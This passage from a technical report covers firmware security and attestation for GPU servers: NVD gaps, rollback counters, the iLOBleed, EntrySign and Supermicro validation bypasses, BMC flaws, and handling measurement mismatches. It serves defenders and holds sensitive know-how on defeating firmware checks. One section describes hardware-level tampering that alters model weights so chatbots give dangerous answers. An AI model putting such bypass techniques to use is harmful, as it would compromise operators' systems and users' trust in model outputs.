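NVD's coverage of NVIDIA's firmware is uneven. NVD's *CVE-2025-23302 Detail* (2025), the entry for the NVSwitch flaw, contains NVIDIA's description but no assessment by NVD. OpenCVE's *CVE-2024-0114* (2025) shows that NVD had marked the HMC flaw "Deferred" despite its high severity. A scanner that relies on NVD's analysis could miss both flaws.

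The firmware of NVIDIA's DGX Spark, a small desktop machine for AI developers, is a better example. For a flaw from August 2026, Enginsight's *CVE-2026-24263* (2026) shows an NVD entry that names the specific product and covers versions below 1.110.13. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *NVIDIA security advisory (AV26-849)* (2026) gives the same limit. A program can apply this rule without further interpretation.

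Other databases try to fill the gaps automatically, but not always correctly. vuln.today's *CVE-2025-23301* states that no vendor patch is available for the VBIOS flaw, but NVIDIA had released an update with its bulletin two days before the CVE record appeared. An operator who trusted this entry might leave the flaw in place unnecessarily.

Server makers publish their own advisories after NVIDIA's. A file from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, which CIRCL republishes, contains an NVIDIA bulletin of 24 July 2025, a Dell advisory of 25 July and a Lenovo advisory of 13 August. In GCVE's copy of a later file, NVIDIA's bulletin is dated 8 October 2025, and the advisories from HP, Dell and Lenovo are dated within the next six days. In these cases, an operator who waited for the server maker's advisory would have learned of the flaws one to twenty days after NVIDIA announced them.

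### Sites without internet access

Some operators keep their servers disconnected from the internet for security. A verifier without internet access can read stored manifests, but a stored manifest doesn't show whether NVIDIA has revoked its certificate.

Stored status answers go out of date quickly. In an NVIDIA example, the service produced an answer at 05:56 on 11 September 2024 and listed the next update for the same time the following day. A site that required current answers would have to import new ones every day.

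Stored answers also lack the usual protection against replay, because they cannot contain a random number the verifier has just generated. The offline verifier has to rely on the answer's signature and date instead, and it needs a clock that the operator cannot turn back.

The site's owner can choose a longer interval, at a calculable cost. Suppose the owner collects new answers every seven days and takes two days to inspect them before bringing them inside. If NVIDIA revokes a certificate just after one collection, the next collection takes place seven days later and reaches the verifier after nine. A withdrawn release can therefore keep passing for up to nine days:

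longest delay = time between collections + time for inspection and transfer

The owner can import CSAF files in the same way and compare them with the inventory inside the site. Each result should include the date of the data used, because "no known flaws" from a six-month-old copy is much weaker evidence than the same result from yesterday's copy.

The company with the Dell servers also asked whether it had to install the fix, since its network was isolated and an attacker would need local access. In a CVSS score, "local" means that the attacker can already run code on the machine, for example through an ordinary user account or a program that someone brought in. Isolation makes an attack harder, but it does not protect against a dishonest user or a malicious file in an approved transfer.

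### The intrusion at NHN Cloud

NHN Cloud, one of South Korea's largest cloud companies, announced on 6 December 2026 that intruders had exploited flaws in NVIDIA GPU drivers at its data centre in Gwangju. The first attempt took place at about 5:25 a.m. on 29 November, according to *英伟达GPU被曝存在漏洞*, a report on the company's notice by the Chinese outlet TMTPost.

According to KBY Technologies' *NHN Cloud Nvidia GPU Driver Breach* (2026), the intruders reached a container (an isolated environment for running a program), and malicious code later turned up on some hypervisors. Some customers' virtual servers had communicated with outside addresses. By 7 December, NHN Cloud had not confirmed any leak of personal data.

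NHN Cloud did not disclose which driver version or flaws were involved. ThreatRoundup's *NVIDIA Driver Bugs Opened the Door to NHN Cloud’s Hypervisor* (2026) points to five high-severity driver flaws that NVIDIA published on 30 September, but nobody outside the investigation knows whether the intruders used any of them. If they did, the fixes had been public for 60 days before the first attempt. If they used a flaw that NVIDIA did not yet know about, checking the driver version against bulletins could not have warned NHN Cloud.

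There is no public evidence that the intruders changed any GPU's firmware. A GPU can match both of its manifests even if its server runs a vulnerable driver, since neither manifest covers the driver code on the host. But the GPU's report includes the driver version, so a verifier could have compared that version with NVIDIA's bulletins and refused to send work to a server with an outdated driver.

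### Choosing what to accept

The owner of the verifier has to decide what to do with a version that matches its manifest but has a known flaw. The GPU's result includes the driver and VBIOS versions, so the owner can refuse a release that NVIDIA has not revoked. (Independent reviewers can provide further evidence about a release, but few customers have access to such reviews.)

| Policy | Effect | Main cost |
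|---|---|---|
| Refuse only revoked releases | The owner leaves the decision to NVIDIA | Releases with published flaws can stay in use indefinitely |
| Require a minimum version | GPUs with older releases fail as soon as the owner raises the minimum | Someone has to maintain a minimum for each product and driver series |
| Allow a grace period | Operators have a fixed time to install a fix | Attackers can use the published flaw in the meantime |
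| Refuse at once above a severity score | Serious flaws get no grace period | The score may not reflect the risk at this site |
| Refuse any version the owner cannot assess | Gaps in the data cannot lead to acceptance | Safe servers fail because of unclear names or missing records |

A grace period needs a clear starting date. If an owner had allowed 14 days from NVIDIA's bulletin of 24 July 2025, the period would have ended on 7 August, six days before Lenovo's advisory. Starting from the server maker's advisory would be fairer to the operator but would leave the customer's data at risk for longer. At NHN Cloud, if the intruders used the flaws from September, a 30-day limit would have excluded the vulnerable drivers a month before the first attempt, while a 90-day limit would still have allowed them.

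Refusing outdated firmware is disruptive because an operator cannot update a busy server without interrupting its work. The GPU-tray update in release 25.10.1 takes about 12.5 minutes from the previous version, but the operator also has to move customers' work elsewhere and restart the whole machine. If an owner raised the minimum version for a large fleet on the day a bulletin came out, most of the fleet's GPUs could become unavailable at once.

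An owner can limit this cost by basing the decision on the job. The VBIOS flaw from March 2025 could only stop a GPU from working, so an affected GPU might be acceptable for a repeatable test run. A flaw that exposed GPU memory would justify refusing the GPU immediately for a job with confidential model weights. The owner should also treat "affected" and "could not determine" as separate results, because an operator can fix an affected version by installing an update, while an unclear one may need only an answer from the vendor.

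## 2021 to 2026: Firmware that is outdated, forged or misreported

A minimum version protects a customer only if the server runs the version it reports and cannot go back to an older one. Several attacks since 2021 have shown how this can fail. Malware in HPE's server management controllers blocked updates but displayed the new version number. AMD processors and Supermicro BMCs accepted altered firmware that their makers had not approved.

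### Old firmware with a valid signature

In a *rollback*, an attacker installs an older firmware version that has known flaws but still carries the vendor's valid signature. The attacker needs only the ability to install firmware, which a data-centre operator already has, and can reinstall the current version afterwards.

The defence is a hardware counter, c, that can only go up. Each firmware image contains a security version number, s, and the device starts an image only if s ≥ c. Once the vendor or operator is satisfied with a new release, the device raises c to that release's number.

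In the earlier example, release 5.1 has security version number 6, while 5.2 and 5.3 both have 7. All three releases start when the counter is at 6, but 5.1 won't start when it is at 7. The operator can still switch between 5.2 and 5.3.

*FAARM* (Hasan, 2025) proposes a counter of this kind for Arm's Mali GPUs, which are common in phones. On these GPUs, the driver loads firmware for a small internal controller, and nothing checks the firmware's signature. In the MOLE attack, someone who controlled the operating system's kernel could load altered firmware, copy protected data at over 40 megabytes per second and change the results of AI models. Hasan's design adds a signature check and a stored version number. It has only run in a software simulation, where the check took 1.34 milliseconds on average.

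Hasan's rule accepts a firmware version only if it is higher than the last accepted one. Taken literally, this would also reject the current firmware when the driver reloaded it at the next start, so a practical counter also has to accept a version equal to the last one.

### Why the counter belongs in the attestation report

Suppose that a customer checks two GPUs, and that the update on GPU B never raised its counter:

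| | GPU A | GPU B |
|---|---|---|
| Firmware hash | Matches release 5.2 | Matches release 5.2 |
| Security version number of the running firmware | 7 | 7 |
| Counter | 7 | 6 |
| Can the operator go back to 5.1? | No | Yes |

Without the counter, the two reports give the customer the same information. The operator could pass the check with GPU B, reinstall 5.1 an hour later and exploit its flaw after the next restart.

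A customer who demanded a new report after every restart would notice the rollback, unless the old firmware let the operator forge that report, as in AMD's first SEV design. Customers do not have to rely on catching the rollback in time if they know that the counter rules out 5.1.

The customer also can't assume that rollback protection is on. In *More information on iLOBleed Rootkit* (2022), a thread on HPE's customer forum, an employee of the Iranian security firm Amnpardaz pointed out that HPE's iLO 5 controller can block downgrades, but only after an administrator enables the setting. A report that included this setting would let an outsider check whether it is on.

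The counter's value has to come from hardware or permanent code, not from the running firmware, and the report's signature has to cover it. AMD's SEV-SNP reports contain a comparable value, the committed version.

### What a counter costs the operator

Operators sometimes have good reasons to reinstall an older release. For example, this is often the fastest repair when a new release makes a network card unreliable. An anti-rollback counter allows it only if the two releases have the same security version number.

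Oracle introduced such a restriction in version 5.0.0 of ILOM, the firmware of its server management controllers. According to Oracle's *Firmware Downgrade Package Restrictions*, ILOM permits a downgrade only if the older package's security level is at least as high as the installed one's. An operator of X8-2 servers complained on Oracle's customer forum, in *Arbitrarily ILOM firmware downgrade is no longer supported*, about losing "an easy solution to avoid ILOM glitches".

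Dell's iDRAC9 controller can be downgraded to firmware from before February 2021 in two steps. From version 4.40.40.00, the controller requires firmware images to contain a newer certificate, so it refuses the older images. Dell's *PowerEdge* support page tells administrators to install version 4.40.10.00 first, which accepts both the old and new certificates. This lets an operator replace a faulty release, but an attacker with the same access can follow the same steps.

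A counter can also cause trouble with spare parts. If a fleet still runs firmware 5.1 and a replacement GPU arrives with its counter at 7, the operator cannot install 5.1 on it and must either run mixed versions or update the whole fleet.

There are two ways to reduce these drawbacks. The operator can try a release before raising the counter, as AMD's provisional updates allow, but the device remains open to rollback during the trial. The vendor can add the security fix to the older release and reissue that release with the higher number. This gives operators a safe version to return to but creates more work for the vendor.

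### iLOBleed: a false version number

iLO is HPE's name for the BMC in its servers. On 28 December 2021, Amnpardaz reported that it had found malware, which it named iLOBleed, inside the firmware of iLO 4. According to The Record's *Threat actor uses HP iLO rootkit to wipe servers* (2021), Amnpardaz had investigated several incidents at Iranian organisations since 2020. The malware survived reinstallation of the operating system and repeatedly wiped the server's disks.

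When an administrator tried to update iLO, the malware blocked the update, simulated its progress and displayed the new version number. Its developers had overlooked the login page, which HPE had redesigned between versions, so the infected controller reported version 2.55 but still had the interface of version 2.30. Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* describes this mismatch as the visible sign of an infection.

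It is unclear how the attackers first got in. HPE (2022) attributed iLOBleed to a vulnerability it had fixed in 2017. It told customers to install the fix and said that iLO 5 was not affected.

Amnpardaz's employee objected on the forum that updating was not enough. On an infected server, the malware would fake the installation of the fix. On a clean, updated server, an attacker could roll iLO back to a vulnerable version, infect it and then display the newer version number. The employee also wrote that Amnpardaz had seen attacks on fully updated servers, including ones with iLO 5, although it had found the persistent malware only in iLO 4. HPE's advice was sound for servers that had not yet been attacked, but administrators could not reliably tell which servers those were. Amnpardaz released a free scanner in January 2022.

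A signed hardware measurement would have exposed iLOBleed, because the hash of the infected firmware would not have matched any HPE release. The measurement would have had to come from outside the running iLO firmware, because iLOBleed had infected that firmware. An inventory tool that queried iLO for its version would have recorded 2.55.

Detecting the rollback that Amnpardaz described would have required a different check, because the controller would briefly have run genuine old firmware, whose hash matches a genuine old reference value. A minimum security version number would have caught this, but only if the verifier requested a report while the old firmware was running.

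### AMD: microcode with a forged signature

In 2025, five Google researchers disclosed a flaw in how AMD processors check the signature on microcode. An attacker with administrator rights on the host could load microcode that AMD had not signed. In the conference talk *EntrySign*, Google security engineer spq (2025) reported that the flaw affected AMD processors from the first Zen generation to Zen 5, and that attackers could use arbitrary microcode to change how these processors carry out instructions.

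The flaw mattered most to customers of protected virtual machines, because the data-centre operator has the rights needed to exploit it. AMD rated its severity 7.2 out of 10 and acknowledged that it could expose and alter the contents of a protected virtual machine.

AMD's fix has two parts. New microcode, which comes with a BIOS update, stops the processor from accepting forged microcode. On some processors, a new version of the SEV firmware also lets a customer confirm the fix remotely through the attestation report. AMD lists these minimum versions:

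| Processor | SEV firmware | SNP security version number |
|---|---|---|
| Milan (Epyc 7003) | 1.55.29 | 24 |
| Genoa (Epyc 9004) | 1.55.40 | 23 |

The customer's verifier can reject any Milan server with a number below 24. The signing key depends on this number, so the customer does not have to rely on the operator's claim that the update took place.

AMD delivered these fixes to server makers in mid-December 2024, about seven weeks before it published its bulletin on 3 February 2025. It did not add Zen 5, which includes the Turin server processors, to the list of affected products until 7 April. Someone who read the bulletin in February and never checked it again could have kept treating Turin as unaffected.

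More than a year later, an operating system update alone still could not fully correct the flaw, according to Ubuntu's *EntrySign* (2026). A server without the BIOS update cannot load newer microcode because it cannot check the new signature format. If an older Linux kernel tries to load it anyway, the processor may fall back to the microcode in its outdated BIOS, so the microcode version can drop after an attempted update with no attacker involved. Newer kernels avoid this by loading the last compatible microcode, from October 2025. Either way, the server misses all microcode fixes released after that.

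AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the minimum microcode numbers that a verifier can use to check for a later fix. The minimum depends on the type of processor, and in base 16 the values are: 56 for Genoa, 51 for Genoa-X and 1B for Bergamo. These are the last two digits of the full microcode versions. All three types belong to the Epyc 9004 series, so a single minimum of 1B for the series would accept outdated microcode on Genoa and Genoa-X.

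Comparing firmware with reference values would probably have missed the forged microcode. AMD's report identifies microcode by a security version number rather than by a hash, and forged microcode could carry the number of a genuine release. The version number depends on a check, and the flaw was in that check. Since the fix, a customer can use the new version number to confirm that the check works again, but the number gives no assurance about data the server handled earlier.

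### Supermicro: altered images that passed validation

In January 2025, Supermicro disclosed a flaw in its BMC firmware that NVIDIA's security researchers had found. The flaw, the first of a series, let an attacker with administrator access to the BMC install an altered firmware image and gain lasting control of both the BMC and the server's main operating system. The validation code relied on information inside the image it was checking, so an altered image could pass the signature check.

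Binarly, a company that sells firmware security products, got around Supermicro's fix. Ivanov (2025), in *Broken Trust*, reported this in September together with a similar flaw on other boards. Binarly then defeated the next fixes too, as Ivanov (2026), in *Have you patched?*, described in January. The minimum safe version for the two boards that Binarly tested rose each time:

| Flaw published | Fixed version, X12STW-F board | Fixed version, X13SEM-F board |
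|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 01.06.17 | Not part of this fix |
| September 2025 | 01.07.03 | 01.05.01 |
| January 2026 | 01.08.08 | 01.06.10 |

Supermicro listed boards from its X11 to X14 generations in its September bulletin. It said in both that bulletin and the January 2026 one that it knew of no malicious use. A verifier's owner who had required the September version would have accepted BMCs that could still install forged firmware.

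The X13SEM-F board has a root-of-trust feature that should have limited the damage. Binarly changed part of the BMC's kernel, the core of its operating system, and the altered kernel still ran because the feature checked only the bootloader, the program that starts the kernel. Binarly could also roll this board's firmware back from version 01.04.15 to 01.02.33.

Ivanov examined the January 2026 versions and concluded that they fix the flaws and block rollback. Older images fail the new checks because Supermicro has changed the internal layout of its images, not because the firmware uses a counter. Supermicro did not replace its signing key, so the signatures on the old images remain valid. On the X13SEM-F, the earlier checks ran in a separate protected environment, but the new check runs inside the BMC's ordinary operating system, where an attacker who already has full control could bypass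 it.

Whether a measurement would have caught the altered kernel depends on where the value came from:

| Source of the value | Result with the altered kernel |
|---|---|
| Version number from the BMC's running firmware | Whatever the altered firmware supplies |
| Hash from the flawed validation code | Match |
| Hash of the bootloader alone | Match |
| Hash of the bootloader, kernel and other programs, from a separate chip | Mismatch |

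The second row is a match because the validation code calculated the same hash for Binarly's image as for the genuine one. The third is a match because Binarly left the bootloader unchanged. Only a component outside the BMC that read all of the code, from locations the image could not redefine, would have produced a different hash. That component would have to skip the settings area, which changes in normal use.

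Supermicro's *Security Center* advertises system attestation that detects changes to hardware and firmware. A customer relying on it against this kind of attack would need to know which component takes the measurements and how much of the BMC's firmware they cover.

A BIOS flaw from June 2025 was easier to detect. According to CERT/CC's *A vulnerability in Insyde H2O UEFI application allows for digital certificate injection* (2025), an attacker who could change a stored setting could make Insyde's BIOS firmware accept the attacker's certificate and run the attacker's code before the operating system. A computer that records a hash of each program it starts should still have recorded the hash of this code, which would have matched no reference value. In October 2025, CERT/CC still listed Dell, HPE, Lenovo and Supermicro as "unknown", so their customers could not tell from its notice whether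 their computers had the flaw.

### August 2026: flaws that no version number reveals

In August 2026, HD Moore, founder of the security company runZero, presented more than a dozen new BMC vulnerabilities at the Black Hat conference. TechSpot's *Thousands of server motherboards are vulnerable to controller flaws* (2026) reported that Moore had found more than 86,000 BMCs exposed to the public internet, and that 54% of them had at least one critical vulnerability. Inside corporate networks, nearly 29% of 126,761 BMCs had at least one such vulnerability.

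One group of flaws lets an attacker with network access to the BMC bypass part of its login procedure. The attacker can combine these with other flaws to take full control. TechSpot's list of affected products includes HPE's iLO, Supermicro's BMCs and NVIDIA's systems based on OpenBMC, an open-source BMC program.

Many of the exposed BMCs also have a weakness that researchers published in 2013. Before login, the BMC sends a value that an attacker can use to try to work out the administrator's password. TechSpot put the number of vulnerable BMCs as high as 75,000. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reported 24,129, out of 40,634 hosts that answered in the relevant protocol. The lower number is safer to use because it counts hosts that returned such a value. Moore's total for exposed BMCs, 83,659, is close to TechSpot's.

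The protocol's specification requires this behaviour, so newer firmware does not remove it while the protocol is on. A verifier that compares firmware versions with security bulletins would look for a fixed release that does not exist. The operator has to turn the protocol off or keep the BMC off any network an attacker can reach.

A firmware measurement would not detect an attacker who logged in to the BMC with a stolen password. The firmware would be genuine and its hash would match, but the attacker could restart the server or boot it from a disk image of their choice. The measurement would help only if the attacker then replaced the firmware and a component outside the BMC measured it.

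Moore also warned about how BMCs collect information from a server's network cards, GPUs and power supplies. These parts report their own details over an internal connection that does not authenticate them, so a counterfeit part could send a false version number. An inventory compiled this way is useful for planning updates, but a verifier needs signed SPDM measurements from the parts themselves.

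More of these flaws are likely to appear. Moore used language models to examine 282 firmware versions from 40 vendors, processing 38 billion tokens in one month. This produced 123 confirmed findings and 35 draft advisories for eight vendors. Anyone who maintains minimum BMC versions by hand will have trouble keeping up with findings at that rate.

### October 2026: changing a model's answers from below

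On 29 October 2026, Eclypsium and NVIDIA published a demonstration of an attack on AI infrastructure from below the operating system. Garland (2026) wrote in Eclypsium's *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* that such a compromise could affect a model and its reasoning while staying invisible to traditional security tools. Lyngaas (2026) reported in CNN's *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows* that chatbots could give users faulty and dangerous answers as a result. Geller (2026) wrote in *Hackers could poison AI models by tampering with core infrastructure* that compromising any one hardware component could let attackers change a model's weights.

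Both companies have a commercial interest in this message. Eclypsium's *AI Infrastructure* page advertises a product that checks whether AI hardware is authentic, current and free of compromise, and NVIDIA promotes attestation for its GPUs. The previous December, Eclypsium (2025) had also announced that it was joining NVIDIA's programme for startups.

Independent work makes the danger credible, at least for BMCs. Moore cites 2019 research that used HPE's and Dell's controllers to reach the host's memory without logging in to the host. A BMC that can write to ordinary host memory could alter model weights held there, though memory encryption such as AMD's and Intel's makes this harder. The claim about "any one component" is much broader, since a fan controller and a BMC have very different access to the server.

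Whether a signed measurement would catch this kind of attack depends on what the attacker changes. If the attacker installs altered BMC firmware, a separate chip that measures the BMC would report a hash that matches no reference value. The GPUs' own reports would not show the change, so all eight GPUs could pass while the model gave wrong answers.

If the attacker exploited a flaw in genuine firmware and changed only the model's weights, every firmware hash on the server would still match its reference value. To detect the change, the model's owner would need a separate hash of the weights, calculated after they reached protected memory, because a hash of the file on disk would not reflect changes made during loading.

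## 2024 to 2026: Versions and measurements that change without a declared update

A device's report can also change without an attack. Technicians repair GPUs or swap them for spares, and cloud companies update firmware on the servers that run their customers' virtual machines. A verifier that treats every such change as an attack keeps taking uncompromised servers out of service, but one that ignores these changes may miss a real attack.

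Comparing the new report with the previous one helps to narrow down the cause:

| Since the last report | Likely innocent causes | Possible hostile causes |
|---|---|---|
| Version and measurement both changed | An update that nobody announced, or a spare part with different firmware | A rollback to a release with known flaws |
| Only the measurement changed | A hardware repair, a changed setting, debug mode, or a corrected build with the old version number | Altered firmware that reports the old version number |
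| Only the version changed | An inventory tool that shows a new release before the restart, or new code in a part that nobody measures | Malware that displays a false version number, as iLOBleed did |
| Neither changed after a declared update | A failed installation, or an update still waiting for a restart | Malware or an operator that blocked the update |

A verifier needs earlier reports and a list of expected updates to catch some of these cases. If the version and measurements both change without a declared update, the verifier fetches the manifest for the new version, and the measurements match it. If neither changes after a declared update, the measurements still match the old manifest.

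### Memory repair on Hopper GPUs

Some of NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs use HBM3, a fast memory that the GPU reaches through separate channels. On certain models, the diagnostics that precede a warranty return can permanently disable a faulty channel by programming fuses in the chip. The GPU then works normally, and the customer does not have to return it.

However, the repair changes what the GPU measures. According to NVIDIA, drivers older than 550.127.05 do not recognise the new state as valid, so a genuine GPU can fail attestation with a measurement mismatch. NVIDIA lists five affected releases: 550.54.14, 550.54.15, 550.90.07, 550.90.12 and 550.113. The advisory's title gives the range as 550.0 to 550.90.12, so an operator running 550.113 who read only the title could think that release was unaffected.

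Driver versions 550.127.05 and later accept repaired GPUs. NVIDIA doesn't explain whether the newer drivers load different firmware or their manifests permit more values.

NVIDIA suggests that operators refer their security teams to the advisory to confirm that the failures come from a known hardware change rather than a breach. The advisory cannot confirm this for a particular GPU, because an attacker who altered the firmware of an H100 with driver 550.90.07 could also cause a mismatch. Staff who knew about the advisory might dismiss that mismatch.

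The operator's maintenance records are a better starting point. If the diagnostics switched off a channel in the GPU with that serial number and the mismatches began at the next check, that repair is the likely cause. If nobody has repaired the GPU, the advisory does not explain the failure.

Upgrading the driver looks like an easy test, but it can destroy evidence. A new driver would also replace any altered firmware files that the old one loaded onto the GPU. The GPU would then pass, just as a repaired one would. To tell the two apart, the operator can first install a clean copy of the same driver version:

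| Cause of the mismatch | Result with a clean copy of the same driver | Result with 550.127.05 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Memory repair | Fail | Pass |
| Altered firmware in the driver's files | Pass | Pass |
| Altered VBIOS | Fail | Fail |

This test works only if the clean copies come from a source outside the attacker's control and nobody alters them before the next report. The operator should also keep a copy of the old driver files, which would show what the attacker had changed.

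### H100s that fail after a reboot

Some Google Cloud customers have had a firmware measurement mismatch whose cause neither Google nor NVIDIA has publicly explained. *Recurring firmware measurement mismatch at index 9 after VM reboot on GCP* (lripoll96, 2026), issue 132 in NVIDIA's nvtrust project on GitHub, describes a virtual machine with one H100 and Intel TDX protection. The GPU failed its check after a reboot on 19 February 2026. It passed after a fresh start at 17:19 on 1 March and failed again after an automatic reboot at 12:01 the next day. Further reboots did not fix the problem, but completely stopping the virtual machine and starting it again from Google's console did.

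The report had a valid signature and the right nonce. The driver (580.126.09) and VBIOS (96.00.CF.00.01) matched the versions in their manifests, and both manifests had valid signatures. Only record 9 differed from its reference value, and the GPU returned the same wrong hash each time.

lripoll96 took the repeated hash as a sign that the cause was not random corruption. This does not rule out tampering, since altered firmware would also produce the same hash at every start. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* provides better evidence of an innocent cause. In it, Google lists the mismatch at record 9 as a known issue, recommends a full stop and restart, and states that it is working on a fix with NVIDIA.

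The workaround can hinder an investigation because fully stopping the virtual machine releases its hardware, and the machine may start again on a different GPU. A pass after the restart is good evidence about the new GPU but not the old one. A customer can check for this by comparing the device identities in the two reports.

lripoll96 also asked NVIDIA what record 9 measures. Until customers know this, they cannot judge whether it is safe to ignore. If a customer can't wait for the fix, the safest exception would accept only the one wrong hash that lripoll96 observed, with the same driver and VBIOS, until a fixed date. Any other value in record 9 would then still cause an alarm.

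Debug mode, which NVIDIA calls "devtools", is another possible cause of a mismatch. NVIDIA advises customers to check that the GPU started in production mode. If the mismatch remains even though the GPU started in that mode and the versions are supported, NVIDIA advises them to stop using the system and find a replacement that passes.

The fields for debugging and secure boot were empty in lripoll96's result. lripoll96 described this as a known NVIDIA issue and instead had to query the driver, which reported a production environment.

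When debug mode causes a mismatch, a customer with confidential data should refuse the GPU until it restarts in production mode. The mismatch isn't a false alarm for that customer, because the GPU is in the wrong mode for their work even though its firmware is genuine.

### What repeated false alarms cost

Suppose an operator checks 1,000 GPUs once a day, and one check in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason. The operator gets about one false alarm a day, or 365 a year. If an attacker alters one GPU during the year and the check detects it, only one alarm in 366 is real. By then the staff may routinely restart the GPU and close the case, and the restart could remove the evidence.

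The rate in this example is hypothetical, and there seem to be no published false-alarm rates for GPU firmware. The closest research concerns Keylime, an open-source system that repeatedly compares the software on a server with a list of approved hashes. *PRA-TLS* (2026) describes an experiment by Ruffin and colleagues in which unexpected operating system updates caused uncompromised servers to fail this check. They also found five vulnerabilities that let attackers avoid detection. *PRA-TLS* reports that generating the approved list automatically reduces these problems, but gives no figure for how often the false alarms occurred. Such a figure would be a poor guide to GPU firmware anyway, because operating systems change much more often.

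False alarms are more disruptive when the response is automatic. In *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019), Keylime detected violations in under a second, and the other servers cut off the offending one in about three seconds, which leaves an attacker very little time. But if an operator connected GPU checks to such a system, a repaired H100 with an old driver would be dropped from a training run just as quickly.

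Operators can also dismiss alarms automatically. NICo, NVIDIA's software for managing data-centre machines, uses the first measurements of a machine's start-up as its golden values, on the assumption that nobody has compromised the machine yet. According to NVIDIA's *Measured Boot Attestation*, if the values later change, an administrator can approve a single new report or set a permanent rule that approves every report from every machine and turns its values into new golden values. NVIDIA calls the permanent rule "accept anything" attestation and advises caution, because the system no longer enforces any particular values.

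A less drastic solution is to check only values that rarely change, but these may also be the least useful. In NVIDIA's sample command for automatic approval, NICo records registers 0, 3, 5 and 6. On the Dell server that NVIDIA uses as an example, registers 3 and 6 contain only a marker between two phases of start-up, so most firmware changes would not affect them. Secure Boot was also off on that server, so if an administrator had taken the golden values from it, the approved state would have been a machine with Secure Boot off.

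### Updates underneath a customer's virtual machine

A cloud customer usually doesn't control when the provider updates the firmware. Google Cloud warns that firmware updates to AMD's security processor can happen at any time. The customer's next attestation report may then contain a higher security version number. A verifier that requires the exact previous number will reject that report, so requiring a minimum works better, as long as the verifier records every increase and the customer investigates any decrease.

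Google also manages the firmware that starts each virtual machine. According to Google Cloud's *Verify a Confidential VM instance's firmware*, Google keeps the values in the machine's measurement registers consistent so that an update does not block customers' work. For example, register 0 normally covers the whole firmware image, but Google Cloud's *Confidential VM measurement register contents* explains that Google's does not, for the sake of stability.

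As a result, customers get fewer false alarms, but the register is weak evidence of which firmware is running because Google can replace the firmware without changing the register.

The host processor can provide stronger evidence. Intel TDX provides a hardware-based measurement of the virtual machine's initial firmware, separate from these registers. Google signs a launch endorsement for SEV-SNP and TDX machines, and customers can use it to check that the firmware is genuine. A customer who instead always required one stored hash would get a mismatch after the next firmware update.

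### A declared update that works

An update need not cause false alarms if the verifier has the new reference values before the first device restarts. The operator and the verifier's owner can proceed as follows:

1. The vendor publishes the release and its manifest. The verifier's owner checks the manifest's signature and looks for known flaws in the release.
2. The operator announces which devices it will update, the old and new versions, and a closing date.
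3. The verifier starts to accept the new values and continues to accept the old ones.
4. The operator takes a device out of service, saves a last report with the old values, installs the update and restarts the device.
5. The verifier requests a fresh report with a new nonce. If the report matches the new values, the device returns to service, and the verifier stops accepting the old values from this device.
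6. On the closing date, the verifier withdraws the old values for all devices.

The announcement has to include everything that will change the measurements. Some NVIDIA components have an external root-of-trust chip, which reports measurements of both itself and the component. According to NVIDIA's *eRoT Measurements*, updating either one changes the reported values. If the operator announced only the component's update but also updated the chip, the verifier would detect a change that the announcement did not cover. The chip returns 64 values, and some of them, such as serial numbers, differ between devices. NVIDIA leaves these out of its reference values and tells verifiers to ignore them.

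The verifier's owner also needs an accurate record of what each server ran before the update. NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template* has columns for the deployed configuration, the evidence for it and the person or team responsible. Errors can easily get into such a record. NVIDIA's example lists the AMD Epyc 9555 as a Genoa processor, but it is a Turin (Genoa is the 9004 series). An owner who trusted that label would apply the wrong minimum firmware versions.

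Suppose an operator has 1,000 GPUs, eight in each of 125 servers. It updates five servers first, watches them for two days and then updates 24 a day.

| Day | Action | GPUs with new firmware | GPUs with old firmware |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The verifier starts accepting both sets of values | 0 | 1,000 |
| 1 | The operator updates 5 servers | 40 | 960 |
| 2 and 3 | The operator watches these servers for faults | 40 | 960 |
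| 4 | The operator updates 24 servers | 232 | 768 |
| 5 | The operator updates 24 servers | 424 | 576 |
| 6 | The operator updates 24 servers | 616 | 384 |
| 7 | The operator updates 24 servers | 808 | 192 |
| 8 | The operator updates the last 24 servers | 1,000 | 0 |
| 11 | The verifier withdraws the old values | 1,000 | 0 |

At most 192 GPUs, or 19.2% of the fleet, are out of service at once. The three days between the last batch and the closing date leave time to repeat failed installations.

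If the installation fails on one server on day 5, its eight GPUs still report the old values. These values match the old manifest, so the verifier does not raise an alarm, but the count at the end of the day is 416 instead of 424. The operator can then use the announced list to find the server that was not updated.

Suppose a GPU from the day 4 batch reports the old values again on day 7. A verifier that followed step 5 would fail it because the GPU had already reported the new values, but one that accepted both sets of values from the whole fleet until day 11 would pass it.

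The two-day trial is useful because the operator may be unable to return to the old firmware. NVIDIA does not support downgrading from HGX Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later to 1.7.1 or earlier on servers that use its Secure AI features. Version 1.7.1 also still has the VBIOS debugging flaw that NVIDIA published in September 2025, which is a security reason to avoid it. A verifier's owner should still set a minimum version, because the hardware may not block an unsupported downgrade.

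If the update fixes a serious flaw, waiting leaves GPUs vulnerable for longer. Adding up the number of GPUs still on old firmware each day gives a total of 5,800 GPU-days for this schedule, almost half of which (2,880) come from days 1 to 3. Skipping the two-day trial would reduce the total to 3,880, but a faulty release would reach many more servers before anyone noticed.

### Investigating an unexplained change

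Resetting the GPU and reloading the driver, as NVIDIA advises after a mismatch, often gets a machine back into service quickly but can erase the evidence of an attack. A safer order is:

1. Stop sending new work or keys to the device, but do not restart it yet.
2. Save the report, the certificates, the manifests, the verifier's result and the host's logs on another machine. Then request another report with a new nonce.
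3. Check the signature, the nonce and the certificates. If any of them is invalid, the measurements in the report are not reliable evidence.
4. Compare the device's identity with the one in the last good report. A new identity suggests a replaced part or a virtual machine that has moved to other hardware.
5. Compare the versions, settings and individual records with the last good report. Also compare the manifests with earlier copies, because the vendor may have changed the reference values while the device stayed the same.
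6. Look for an update, a repair or a vendor advisory that explains the change. Get this information from the operator or vendor, not from files on the suspect machine.
7. Check other devices with the same versions.
8. Test one possible cause at a time, for example with a clean copy of the driver or a restart in production mode. Request a new report after each test.
9. Return the device to service only if the tests confirm a harmless cause. Otherwise, replace the device and change all the keys it had access to.

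If many devices fail at once after maintenance, a harmless common cause is more likely. But an attacker who controlled the operator's update system could also alter many at once, so the operator still needs to find the cause.

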